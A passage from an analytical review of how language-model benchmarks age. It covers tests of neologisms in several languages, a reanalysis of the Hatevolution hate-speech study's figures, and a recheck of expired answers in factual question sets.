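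But the substitutes were not synonyms, because the researchers' helpers could choose any word that fitted, whatever its topic. Many neologisms also lack the standard Chinese equivalent that a familiar word usually has. To translate "fossilflation", a human translator would have to write something like "fossil fuel price increases" and rearrange the sentence. Some of the gap therefore reflects how hard these words are to translate, whether or not the system knows them.

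GPT-4's results suggest that this part is substantial. GPT-4 handled 64 of the 100 neologisms correctly on three other checks, such as defining the word. But it correctly translated only 53% of the sentences containing those 64 words, at least 14 points below its score on the sentences with familiar words. For the 13 neologisms on which it did worst in the checks, it translated 31% of the sentences correctly.

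### When the grader doesn't know the word either

Developers rarely pay people to judge every translation. Instead, they use automatic scorers. Many of these are language models trained on translations that people had rated. One of them, COMETKiwi, scores a translation without comparing it to a correct one.

Zheng and colleagues compared several scorers with the human judgements using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the translations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. COMETKiwi agreed best with the human judges, but its correlation was only 0.49, compared with an average of 0.63 for five language pairs in a 2023 contest. The judges ranked Bing first of seven systems, but COMETKiwi ranked it fifth.

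A scorer may therefore go out of date along with the systems it scores. One system translated "doomscrolling" into Chinese as "rolling doom", and a scorer whose training data contains few uses of the word may give the resulting sentence a high score.

The evidence for this is indirect, however. BLEU, an older scorer, only counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, so it has no training data to go out of date. Yet its scores had the lowest correlation with human ratings, 0.24, because good translations of neologisms are often paraphrases. The 2023 contest also used different texts and languages. A better test of whether the trained scorer has gone out of date would compare how well its scores match human ratings on the two versions of the 100 sentences.

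This problem affects graders of definitions less, because they can compare a model's answer with a reference definition without knowing the word. GPT-4 graded the definitions in NEO-BENCH this way and agreed fairly well with a human grader. But when it judged whether a correct definition was better than the reference, it chose the longer one 81% of the time.

### KoNeoBench

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started from yearly surveys of new words in South Korean newspapers. Software found 1,627,371 unfamiliar forms in five years of articles, most of them fragments, misspellings or failed attempts to split a word from its grammatical endings. After automatic filtering, dictionary experts reviewed the remaining forms and kept 1,269. A search for phrases such as "a neologism called" added another 516, for a total of 1,785.

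A term qualified if it named something new, added a new nuance to an existing idea, or was a phrase with a single meaning of its own. The experts excluded names, one-off coinages and foreign words that had not become established in Korean.

The benchmark has four tasks, which Lee and colleagues gave to nine models:

1. Choose the word missing from a sentence, from five options. One of the wrong options is close in meaning, form or context.
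2. Work out which words a blend or abbreviation came from.
3. Sort neologisms by subject, using 16 general categories or 43 specialist fields.
4. Write a dictionary-style definition, first from the word alone and then with a sentence that uses it.

GPT-5.4 did best on all four. It chose the missing word 66% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for all nine models. Its F1 score for finding source words was 50, compared with an average of 27. One Korean word for a dismal stock market blends "hell" with "Kosdaq", a Korean exchange, but GPT-5.4 traced it to "health" and "doctor". Its definitions scored 7.49 out of 10 when it was given only the word and 8.69 when it was also given a usage example.

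A concise, neutral definition of the wrong thing could earn 5 of the 10 points, so a score of 7.49 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the definitions were right. Three points are for style, and two are for matching the tone of the reference definition. A model gets those two automatically if neither definition is approving or disapproving. Gemini graded the definitions. When an expert regraded 250 of them, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71, and Gemini's were slightly higher. The scores are more useful for comparing models, or for comparing one model with and without examples, than for measuring how many words a model knows.

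Twenty native speakers also tried the first three tasks, on 50 words for each setting. GPT-5.4's scores in this table are for the same words:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Linguistics majors | Other native speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing word | 60.0 | 75.0 | 62.6 |
| Source words (F1) | 51.0 | 63.4 | 50.2 |
| Odd one out, general categories | 70.0 | 68.4 | 61.0 |
| Odd one out, specialist fields | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.6 |

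Lee and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to understand neologisms as well as native speakers do. For GPT-5.4, the table supports this only when the model is compared with native speakers who have studied linguistics. The ten people who hadn't studied it scored about the same as the model on the first two tasks and lower on the last two, though some of the differences are unreliable because the test used so few words.

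The low human scores also suggest that some missing-word items have more than one reasonable answer. Kim and colleagues, whose Korean test draws partly on the same newspaper surveys, had a second model check that none of the wrong options fitted the sentence. On that four-option version, even the smaller GPT-5.4 mini chose correctly for 90% of the words from before its knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.4 therefore probably understands the sentences better than its 66% on KoNeoBench suggests. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

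### Recent words and rare words

A word may be difficult for a model because it is recent or because it is rare. If the problem is recency, training on newer text should solve it. But a word that stays rare may stay difficult however often developers update the model. The difference also matters for the argument that fixed tests go out of date, because English had rare words in 1990 too. A model's failure on rare words today therefore doesn't show that a test from 1990 no longer represents the language.

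There is good evidence that models do worse on newer words. In NEO-BENCH, they translated newer words less well. In KoNeoBench, they wrote worse definitions for words from later surveys when they had no usage example, and their scores on the missing-word and source-word tasks generally fell too. On average, the 13 commercial models in Kim and colleagues' test defined 35% of the words from before their cutoffs but only 11% of the later ones.

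But models also did poorly on words from well within their training period. NEO-BENCH includes some words already popular before 2020, and systems still translated these less well than the familiar substitutes. Most of the models in the KoNeoBench study were released after many of its words appeared, so Lee and colleagues also suspect that the words' rarity is part of the problem.

Kim and colleagues' results for words from the newspaper surveys allow a closer look. The table gives the percentage that each model defined correctly without context:

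| Model and knowledge cutoff | 2020 words | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 33 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 67 | 51 | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, February 2026 | 71 | 60 | 62 | 46 | 41 |

The words from 2022 were at least three years old at GPT-5.6 sol's cutoff, yet it couldn't define 38% of them. Its score was 16 points lower on the 2023 words than on the 2022 words, and GPT-5's was 15 points lower, although the models' cutoffs are 17 months apart. If the drop depended only on how long before the cutoff a word appeared, it should come at more recent words for the newer model. The 2023 words were probably harder for some other reason, perhaps because people used them less.

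Most of these words are very rare. Kim and colleagues searched a collection of 12.8 million documents and found that the typical word appeared in only 14 of them if it was at least five years old at a model's cutoff, and in 6 if it was up to a year old. Models defined words with more mentions more accurately. Among words with similar numbers of mentions, accuracy still rose by about 3.5 percentage points for each year a word had been in use. This suggests that both recency and rarity matter, although the researchers could not count mentions in the models' training data.

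The two differ little in practice for a word that appeared shortly before the cutoff, because the training data contains few uses of it either way. The difference is clearer for words such as "long covid", which was new in 2020 and soon very common. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested had lower perplexity on words from 2020 than on later ones, and about half the words from that period concerned the pandemic.

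Results on slang also suggest that a model's exposure to a word matters, as well as the word's age. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese internet expressions. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, scored highest, at 68%, and GPT-5.1 scored 51%. On abbreviations made from the Latin spelling of Chinese words, such as "yyds" ("forever legendary"), GPT-5.1 got 47% right, while DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese model, got 64%. More Chinese slang in DeepSeek's training data is a likelier explanation for this gap than recency, which should have favored the newer model.

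Three native speakers who knew internet slang well defined 86% of a sample. All the models answered with their reasoning mode off, so they may be able to score higher.

Regional slang can also be unfamiliar to a model even when it is not new. *Far Out* (2026), a study of slang in Australian and Indian English, found that Australian expressions remained a problem for seven small models of up to 8 billion parameters.

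Unlike most language tests, neologism tests get easier as they go out of date, because developers train models on later text and the new words become ordinary vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues expected this and planned to add words from after 2023, and Lee and colleagues are preparing words from 2025. The older sentences can still be useful for other purposes; Hatevolution, a study of hate speech tests, reuses some from NEO-BENCH.

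### What usage examples and web search add

People usually meet a new word in a sentence, so asking a model to define the word alone makes the task harder than it is in practice. In KoNeoBench, adding one example raised the nine models' average definition score from 5.93 to 7.18 and reduced the decline for newer words.

Kim and colleagues also compared usage examples with web search. These are the percentages of correct definitions for 46 words that appeared after the cutoffs of all three models:

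| Model | Word alone | With one usage sentence | With web search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 22 | 41 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 41 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search helped much more than a single sentence did, probably because web pages often explain the word directly. Some of the advantage may come from the answer key. For words the researchers collected online, a language model wrote the reference definitions partly from search results, so the tested models may have found the same pages. This makes the comparison less fair, but it doesn't matter to a user who just wants to know what a word means.

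Search also works only if someone has already explained the word online. For nine of the 46 words, none of the three models gave a correct definition with search, but at least one model could define two of those nine from a usage sentence. A developer who wants a system to handle very new words therefore has reason to give it both search and usage sentences.

An example sentence helps a model more when it reveals more of the word's meaning. Zhao and colleagues took 1,058 expressions that three leading models had all failed to define and supplied example sentences. The models then defined 37–50% of the expressions with one example and 53–67% with three. But another language model had written the sentences from the definitions, so they may have revealed more of the meaning than ordinary sentences do. Kim and colleagues used real sentences. When commercial models had failed to define a word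 that appeared after their training cutoff, one sentence let them define it 26% of the time.

The gains from real sentences are also less certain than they look, because a human grader agreed with Kim and colleagues' automatic grader on only 72% of definitions written with a usage sentence, compared with 91% of those written from the word alone.

A full sentence doesn't always provide enough context for a system to handle a new word in a practical task. All the translation systems in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were given neologisms in real sentences, and they got more than half of the translations wrong.

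### Old words with new meanings

Semantic neologisms are the hardest of the three kinds to collect. KoNeoBench, like Kim and colleagues' test, leaves them out because their first use is hard to date. NEO-BENCH could include some because searches for an old word increase when a new sense becomes popular, but they make up less than 9% of its collection. The table gives the number of each kind and the results for the largest Llama 2 model:

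| Kind of neologism | Number in NEO-BENCH | Chosen correctly in a passage | Defined correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexical | 1,092 | 78% | 67% |
| Morphological | 1,196 | 72% | 61% |
| Semantic | 217 | 77% | 48% |

Llama 2 chose semantic neologisms correctly about as often as lexical ones, but was much worse at defining them. Zheng and colleagues explain that models tend to give an old word's most common meaning and translate it literally. GPT-3.5, however, defined semantic neologisms slightly better than morphological ones.

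Phrases made of familiar words can cause the same kind of mistake. An "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer feels unsafe and needs help. One model defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. In another system's translation, the statement that the environment cannot break down "forever chemicals" became a statement that it cannot always break down chemicals.

Perplexity is a poor way to detect such mistakes. Semantic neologisms had the lowest perplexity of the three kinds in NEO-BENCH, because the models had seen the words themselves many times. Entirely new words had the highest, partly because models split unfamiliar words into short, uncommon pieces, yet the models defined and translated the entirely new words best. A developer who used perplexity to find language a model no longer understands would find "long covid" more easily than "ice".

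Zhao and colleagues' Chinese collection has far more semantic neologisms, 850 in all. One is the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects going at once. But the study doesn't compare expressions from before and after each model's cutoff, so it can't show whether the newest senses are the hardest.

GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of the semantic neologisms, and people correctly defined 83% of a sample of them. The models did much better at picking which of four sentences containing the same word used its new sense. GPT-5.1 got 96% right, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models handle different senses well in context.

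The results for smaller models cast doubt on that conclusion. A 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 could define only 19% of the semantic neologisms but picked the right sentence 91% of the time. In the fish-farming item, three sentences are about ponds, feeding fish and a farm, and the fourth is about a woman flirting with several people. A model can pick the fourth as the odd one out without knowing what the phrase means there. A harder test would use sentences in which either sense could fit, like the one about the fisherman who was trolling.

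## Hatevolution: do fixed hate speech tests predict performance on changing language?

When an old word gains a new meaning, a model can make serious mistakes in judging whether a post is hateful. In Britain, "gammon" meant only ham until people began using it as a political insult. The sentence "There were two gammons at the next table" once had one likely reading and now has two, so it is a case of answer shift. Words can also become more or less offensive without changing what they refer to. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, and some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them.

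Hateful vocabulary changes quickly because insults follow political events and people invent new slurs. Some also change spellings to get past filters. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how a fixed list of banned words then misses new slurs and flags posts that aren't hateful. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful words over time, similarly criticizes most existing lists for not recording how a word's senses change.

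Language models can use the rest of the sentence to interpret a word, so they should handle changing language better than a word list does. But developers usually check them on fixed benchmarks, often as part of a safety evaluation. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models that do best on those benchmarks also do best when language changes. They concluded that fixed tests don't reliably predict this, but their published scores support a much narrower conclusion.

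### How the study worked

The study covered 20 models. GPT-4o was the strongest, and the others included GPT-3.5, several sizes of three older open models (FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0), and two commercial moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Far stronger models have come out since.

In the first experiment, the models labelled 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic", and the researchers scored the labels separately for each year. In the second, the models labelled 341 pairs of sentences from NEO-BENCH, in which one sentence contains a neologism and the other has a familiar word in its place.

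The same models also took four fixed benchmarks:

- HateCheck has 3,729 test sentences, some of which differ only in the group they target.
- HateXplain has 1,924 items and focuses on how offensive a text is.
- The Implicit Hate Corpus has 2,149 items and focuses on how openly a text expresses hate.
- Dynabench has 4,120 items that people wrote to fool a model, over several rounds.

The main measure was F1. For hateful posts,

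F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

where a hit is a hateful post that the model labels hateful, a miss is one that it labels harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless post that it labels hateful. Suppose that 50 of 100 posts are hateful, and a model finds 40 of them but also flags 15 harmless ones. Its F1 is 80 / (80 + 10 + 15) = 0.76.

F1 for harmless posts is calculated the same way with the labels swapped, and macro F1 is the average of the two scores. For the first experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues averaged macro F1 over the six years.

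### Did the models get worse from year to year?

Most models had a lower F1 on hateful posts from 2022 than on those from 2017, but a higher F1 on harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely too much on older meanings, which are more common in their training data, and so fail to recognise newer insults.

But F1 also depends on what share of the posts are hateful. In the example above, the model found 80% of the hateful posts and flagged 30% of the harmless ones. If only 30 of the 100 posts had been hateful, the same rates would have given 24 hits, 6 misses and 21 false alarms, and an F1 of 48 / (48 + 27) = 0.64. The score would have been 12 points lower, even though the model was just as good at judging either kind of post.

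The paper doesn't give the share of hateful posts in each year, but one model's scores reveal it. The smallest FLAN-T5 scored zero on hateful posts every year because it never correctly labelled one as hateful. If it simply answered "respectful" every time, its F1 on harmless posts was

F1 = 2q / (1 + q),

where q is the share of posts that are harmless. Its reported scores were 0.6708 in 2017 and 0.8278 in 2022, which give values for q of 50.5% and 70.6%. The share of hateful posts therefore fell from about 50% to 29%. Over the same period, a model that gave the same answer to everything appeared to improve by almost 16 points on harmless posts.

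Figures from Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), who collected the posts, support this estimate. *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* reports that in their full set of 15,000 comments, from which the 3,000 test posts come, the share labelled as attacks fell from 51.9% in 2017 to 38.7% in 2022. The test posts contain a smaller share of attacks because they include all 1,000 comments picked at random, whereas the researchers chose most of the others by methods meant to find more attacks. The yearly shares calculated from FLAN-T5's scores, weighted by the number of comments per year, average about 32%, which matches the share of attacks in the test set.

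With the share of hateful posts known, a model's two F1 scores for a year are enough to work out its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. This table gives the results of that calculation for four models, with the F1 each would have had on hateful posts in 2022 if only the share of hateful posts had changed:

| Model | F1, 2017 | F1 expected, 2022 | F1 reported, 2022 | Hit rate, 2017 and 2022 | False-alarm rate, 2017 and 2022 |
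|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.762 | 0.635 | 0.603 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| mT0-large | 0.505 | 0.384 | 0.381 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.494 | 0.461 | 0.443 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.748 | 0.645 | 0.557 | 74%, 66% | 23%, 30% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues illustrate the decline with mT0-large, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate hardly changed. For GPT-4o, the falling share of hateful posts accounts for about four-fifths of the drop. The rest comes from more false alarms, whereas failing to recognise newer insults would have made it miss more hateful posts.

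FLAN-T5-xl got worse on both measures. But several models' scores are consistent with a 2017 sample of only 120 posts, about 60 of them hateful, so each of FLAN-T5-xl's changes could easily be chance. By contrast, GPT-3.5's hit rate rose from about 87% to 93%.

Perspective did poorly in both years, missing about two-thirds of the attacks. But the yearly scores are weak evidence that changing language made the models worse. Hit and false-alarm rates for each year would have been better evidence because, unlike the yearly scores, they don't depend on how many posts are hateful.

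### What the Reddit posts contain

The posts are also a poor sample of changing English. Haber and colleagues set out to collect comments in the languages of Singapore and filtered out those written only in English. About 81% of the 15,000 comments are in Indonesian and 11% in Malay, and most come from a forum about Indonesia. *Hatevolution* describes its data as the English version of this collection. This is apparently the version Haber and colleagues made with Google Translate, since only 37 of the 3,000 test comments were originally in English.

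Translation can erase the changes that the experiment was meant to detect. If an Indonesian insult was new in 2021, Google Translate may have translated it literally or replaced it with an older English word, much as translation systems did with "doomscrolling" in NEO-BENCH. Haber and colleagues found that an English model trained and tested on the translations caught 49.6% of the attacks. The best model on the original comments caught 68.2%, though the two models also differed in other ways.

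The annotators looked for online attacks, which Haber and colleagues define as anger, aggression or malice directed at an identifiable target. About 71% of the attacks were on individuals and only 9% on social groups, which means few of the posts are hate speech in the usual sense. All three annotators agreed on just under half of the comments, so some gold answers are doubtful regardless of the year.

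The annotators also did all their labelling after the collection ended in August 2022. A comment from 2017 therefore has a label from people who read it about five years later, and the experiment can't show whether readers in 2017 would have judged it differently. Measuring answer shift would require labels from both dates.

Most of the comments were also written before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The known cutoffs run from September 2021 to October 2023, and GPT-4o's is more than a year after the last comment. Lazaridou and colleagues tested their models on text from after the training period, but most of the models in this experiment were not tested that way.

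### How often a new word changed the label

The sentence pairs provide a more direct test. The label flip rate is the share of pairs on which a model gives the two sentences different labels:

label flip rate = pairs with different labels / all pairs.

Six of the 20 models flipped their label on more than 10% of pairs, with FLAN-T5-large the highest at 16.0%. GPT-4o flipped on 9.4%. Perspective flipped on 2.9% and had the highest macro F1 on these sentences. Larger models didn't reliably flip less.

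A low flip rate isn't good in itself. Four models had a rate of zero, but three of them gave every sentence the same label, as Di Bonaventura and colleagues point out. The fourth, a small DeepSeek model, gave usable answers so rarely that there were almost no pairs to flip.

Hatevolution treats the two sentences in a pair as having the same meaning, so it counts every flip as a mistake. But the familiar words in NEO-BENCH aren't always synonyms for the new ones, so some flips may be reasonable. The experiment also has no control in which one familiar word replaces another, so it can't show how many flips happened because a word was new.

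Very few of the sentences are hateful. Three of the researchers labelled them and agreed fairly well, but they didn't report how many they judged hateful, so the number has to be estimated with the same formula. The Moderation API, which gave every sentence the same label, had a macro F1 of 0.4841. Its F1 on harmless sentences was therefore 0.968, which means about 94% of the 341 sentences were harmless and around 21 were hateful. GPT-3.5 flipped on about 50 pairs, so more than half of its flips must have been on harmless sentences. These errors aren't evidence that models miss new forms of hate, though they matter to people whose posts a filter removes.

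The results also give little evidence that the newest words were the hardest. GPT-4o flipped on 10.4% of pairs with words from 2020, 7.8% with words from 2021 and 9.0% with words from 2022. Semantic neologisms, the category closest to "gammon", caused slightly fewer flips on average (5.3%) than the other two kinds (6.4% and 6.5%). The figures imply only about 47 semantic pairs, so one percentage point is about half a pair.

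### Do fixed tests put the models in a different order?

The study's main conclusion is about rankings. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is negative when two orders tend to be opposite. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests.

Seven of the eight published correlations between fixed tests and changing language are negative, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The interval for HateCheck and the yearly posts, for example, runs from −0.59 to 0.13. The study therefore failed to demonstrate agreement, but even taken at face value, its figures don't establish that models with high scores on fixed tests do worse on changing language.

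The published correlations also don't match the published scores. For HateCheck and the yearly posts, ranking the 20 models by the scores in the paper gives squared differences that add up to 396, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 396 / (20 × 399) = 0.70.

The paper reports −0.27. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives equally different results:

| Fixed test | Yearly posts, published | Yearly posts, recalculated | Neologism pairs, published | Neologism pairs, recalculated |
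|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The paper describes no step that would explain the difference. Its reported correlations between the fixed tests also don't match the scores. It reports 0.39 for HateCheck and Dynabench, but the correlation calculated from their scores is 0.93.

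The recalculated figures for the neologism pairs are based on ranking the models by macro F1. Ranking them by flip rate instead gives a correlation with HateCheck of about −0.6, which doesn't match the published figure either. Models that gave every sentence the same label would rank highest by flip rate.

The lowest recalculated correlation is 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.78 by the paper's method, so all eight intervals now exclude zero. The intervals should probably be wider, because the method treats the 20 models as independent, though many are different sizes or versions of the same few systems. Still, the models rank in a broadly similar order on fixed tests and on tests of changing language.

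Much of that agreement comes from weak models that did badly on everything. Among the 12 models that scored best on the yearly posts, the correlations between those scores and scores on the four fixed tests are between −0.17 and 0.02. A developer choosing between reasonably good models would therefore have learned little from the fixed tests. The top model on HateCheck and the Implicit Hate Corpus came ninth on the yearly posts, and the top model on Dynabench came tenth. The top model on HateXplain came second.

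### The models trained to resist trick questions

The disagreement near the top comes mainly from four versions of RoBERTa. Their developers trained them on successive rounds of Dynabench, so each later version learned from more examples that people wrote to fool a model. Without these four, the recalculated correlations between the fixed tests and the yearly posts rise to between 0.75 and 0.90.

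The table gives their macro F1 on two fixed tests and in the two experiments:

| Version | HateCheck | Dynabench | Yearly posts | Neologism pairs | Label flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After round 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 3.5% |
| After round 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 5.9% |
| After round 3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 5.0% |
| After round 4 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 6.5% |

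Between the first version and the last, the score on HateCheck rose by more than 30 points, while the score on the yearly posts stayed about the same. This is the study's best evidence that a fixed test can mislead. It doesn't depend on the faulty correlations, and the changing share of hateful posts can't explain it, because all four versions labelled the same posts. The extra training also did not make the models more robust to new words, although the differences in macro F1 on the sentence pairs depend on very few hateful sentences.

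But the cause may have little to do with time. Dynabench's test items come from the same project as the training examples, so the later versions had already been trained on similar material. HateCheck's items are also sentences written for a test, whereas the yearly posts are mostly translated insults aimed at individuals. The extra rounds of training may have made the models better at sentences written for tests, which wouldn't help much with ordinary Reddit comments from any year. Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that this kind of training can produce unrealistic data, and they cite an earlier study in which it made models worse at answering ordinary questions.

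To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test the four versions on the same kind of English posts from different years. If the later versions lost their advantage only on newer posts, changing language would be a plausible cause. If they had no advantage in any year, the type of text would be the more likely cause.

### Newer work on hate speech over time

There seems to be no published reply to *Hatevolution* or correction of its correlations. Other researchers have continued to collect examples of hate speech with known dates. *ParsHate* (2026) uses tweets originally written in Persian from 2013 to 2022, which avoids the translation problem.

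The researchers trained detection models on a separate collection of Persian tweets and then tested them on tweets from each year. The models did worse on the early years, and the paper suggests that models trained on recent posts have difficulty with older ones. Training on tweets from all the years gave steadier results. But these training tweets also came from the same collection as the test tweets and were labeled under the same rules, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with dates.

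The result concerns older posts, but a platform mainly needs to detect hate in new ones. A model trained on posts from every year up to 2022 has seen none of the insults people invented in 2023.

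## When the recorded answers expire: five factual question sets rechecked in 2025

SelfAware, a test released in May 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" The gold answer is China, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. UN DESA's *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country* projected that India would pass China in April 2023, so the gold answer had probably expired a month before the test came out.

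SelfAware's answers are older than the test itself. SelfAware was introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) to test whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. For comparison, it also includes 2,337 answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, three tests published between 2016 and 2018.

The hate speech experiments couldn't measure answer shift. It is easier to measure with factual questions, since a researcher can look up today's answer. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Xunyi Jiang and three colleagues did this for SelfAware and four other tests.

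### How the recheck worked

The other four tests were TriviaQA, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and BoolQ, which has only yes-or-no questions. The procedure was as follows:

1. Ask a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, three times whether each question has a checkable answer that can change over time. Keep the questions that get at least two yeses.
2. Search Wikipedia for the current answer and have GPT-4o-mini extract it.
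3. If Wikipedia doesn't cover the question, break it into smaller questions and search the wider web, up to 15 times, until Qwen2.5-14B judges that it has enough facts to answer.
4. Put the question to eight models, and have a language model judge whether their answers match the gold answer and the current one.

The searches took place on 18 and 19 July 2025. The eight models were four versions of Llama, two versions of Qwen2.5, one version of Ministral, and GPT-4o-mini. All came out between July 2023 and September 2024, and far stronger models have replaced them.

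People checked a sample from each stage. In the first stage's sample of 150 questions, Qwen found every time-sensitive one, but the reported accuracy implies that about one in six of the questions it picked were not time-sensitive.

### The three measures

For each time-sensitive question, let g be the gold answer, c the current answer and m the model's answer. With n such questions,

Dataset Drift Score = (number with g ≠ c) / n

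Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number with m = c and m ≠ g) / n

Temporal Alignment Gap = (number with m = c) / n − (number with m = g) / n.

The first measure is how much of the answer key has expired, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the number of currently correct answers that the test marks wrong. The third is the model's real accuracy minus its score on the test.

Suppose someone rechecked these five questions in July 2025:

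| Question | Gold answer | Current answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country? | China | India | India |
| Prime minister of Canada? | Justin Trudeau | Mark Carney | Justin Trudeau |
| Tallest building? | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa |
| Men's 100 m record holder? | Usain Bolt | Usain Bolt | Tyson Gay |
| Known moons of Saturn? | 62 | 274 | 274 |

Three of the five gold answers have expired, so the drift score is 60%. The old key marks two correct answers, India and 274, as wrong, so the misleading rate is 40%. The model matches three current answers and two gold ones, so the gap is 60% − 40% = 20 points. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the old key also gives the model credit for an outdated answer, Trudeau.

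### What share of each test had expired

The published range of 24% to 64% for outdated answers covers only the time-sensitive questions. On 8% to 24% of those questions, the models lost credit for correct current answers. The fourth column below multiplies the two before it, to give the share of each whole test:

| Test and year | Time-sensitive share of test | Outdated share of time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of whole test | Correct answers marked wrong, share of time-sensitive questions |
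|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware, 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 11–22% |

In the published reviews of *When Benchmarks Age*, a peer reviewer did the same multiplication and asked why the researchers hadn't. They replied that only time-sensitive questions can be affected, so a share of the whole test understates the bias. That is a good reason to report those questions separately, but developers usually publish a score for the whole test. The largest loss on any whole test was about 4.5 points, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. The old answer key also gave the model some undeserved points, so replacing all the expired answers would have raised its score by only about 3 points. On TriviaQA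 the gain would have been 0.2 points.

The effect is much larger for anyone using these questions to find out which model is more up to date. On TruthfulQA's 160 time-sensitive questions, Qwen2.5-14B beat GPT-4o-mini 40% to 36% when scored against the gold answers, but GPT-4o-mini won 51% to 41% when scored against the current ones.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on four tests, and Qwen2.5-14B had the highest on the fifth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are penalized more by outdated answer keys because they have learned more current facts. But these two models had also helped produce the current answers by extracting them from search results. Some of the agreement between their test answers and the current answers could therefore come from a model making the same mistake during both extraction and testing.

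### Two drift scores that can't be right

The 64% for BoolQ is suspicious because its answers are only yes or no. Answers chosen by coin toss would have differed from the gold answers about 50% of the time. For the 64% to be accurate, most of the answers would have to have flipped in six years.

The paper's other results rule this out. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, and the test marked it wrong on 17.1%. On the remaining 60.7%, its answer matched both the current answer and the gold one, so those gold answers can't have expired. At most 39.3% can have. Because there are only two possible answers, the results also give an estimate:

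drift = 2 × misleading rate − alignment gap.

For GPT-4o-mini this is 2 × 17.1 − 4.4 = 29.8%. The other seven models give figures between 26% and 29%.

The 24% for Natural Questions has the opposite problem. When answers can take any form, the same formula gives a minimum, because it counts an expired answer only if the model's own answer reveals it. For GPT-4o-mini, the minimum is 35%, which is 11 points above the published score. An inconsistent judge could explain a small discrepancy, but probably not one this large.

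Both doubtful scores, 63.78% and 24.19%, match the accuracy that the paper reports elsewhere for Qwen2.5-14B on the same two tests. Most likely, someone copied the wrong numbers into the table. If so, about 4% of all BoolQ questions are outdated, rather than 9%, and at least 3.6% of those in Natural Questions are.

The published scores don't rise steadily with the age of the test either. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart and have the highest and lowest scores, while TruthfulQA has almost the same score as TriviaQA, which is five years older. Correcting the two doubtful scores would remove most of the spread, but five tests would still be too few to estimate how fast answers expire. A test's release date also doesn't reliably show how old its answers are, as SelfAware illustrates.

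### Expired answers and answers that were never right

Errors in the search can look like drift. People judged about 90% of 105 retrieved answers to be accurate. If the other 10.5% all differed from the gold answers, a true drift of 30% would appear as

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.105 = 37%,

which is TriviaQA's published score.

The check could also make the opposite error and confirm an expired answer if the web search returned an old fact. The search instructions told the model to accept facts that gave a reasonable answer even if they were "not the most recent".

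The drift score also counts any gold answer that was wrong from the start. In reply to the reviewer, the researchers gave the BoolQ question "Do you have to pay to use the ITV Hub?" as an example. The gold answer is yes, which they considered outdated because viewers of the British streaming service can now watch for free with adverts. But the passage supplied with the question describes a paid version, ITV Hub+, that removed the adverts. The ordinary version was apparently free already, so the gold answer was probably a mistake.

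A control group of gold answers that can't change, such as the year of a battle, would help to separate these causes. If the same search disagreed with 10% of them, about 10 percentage points of the measured drift would be error.

### ViAdminShift: old and new answers side by side

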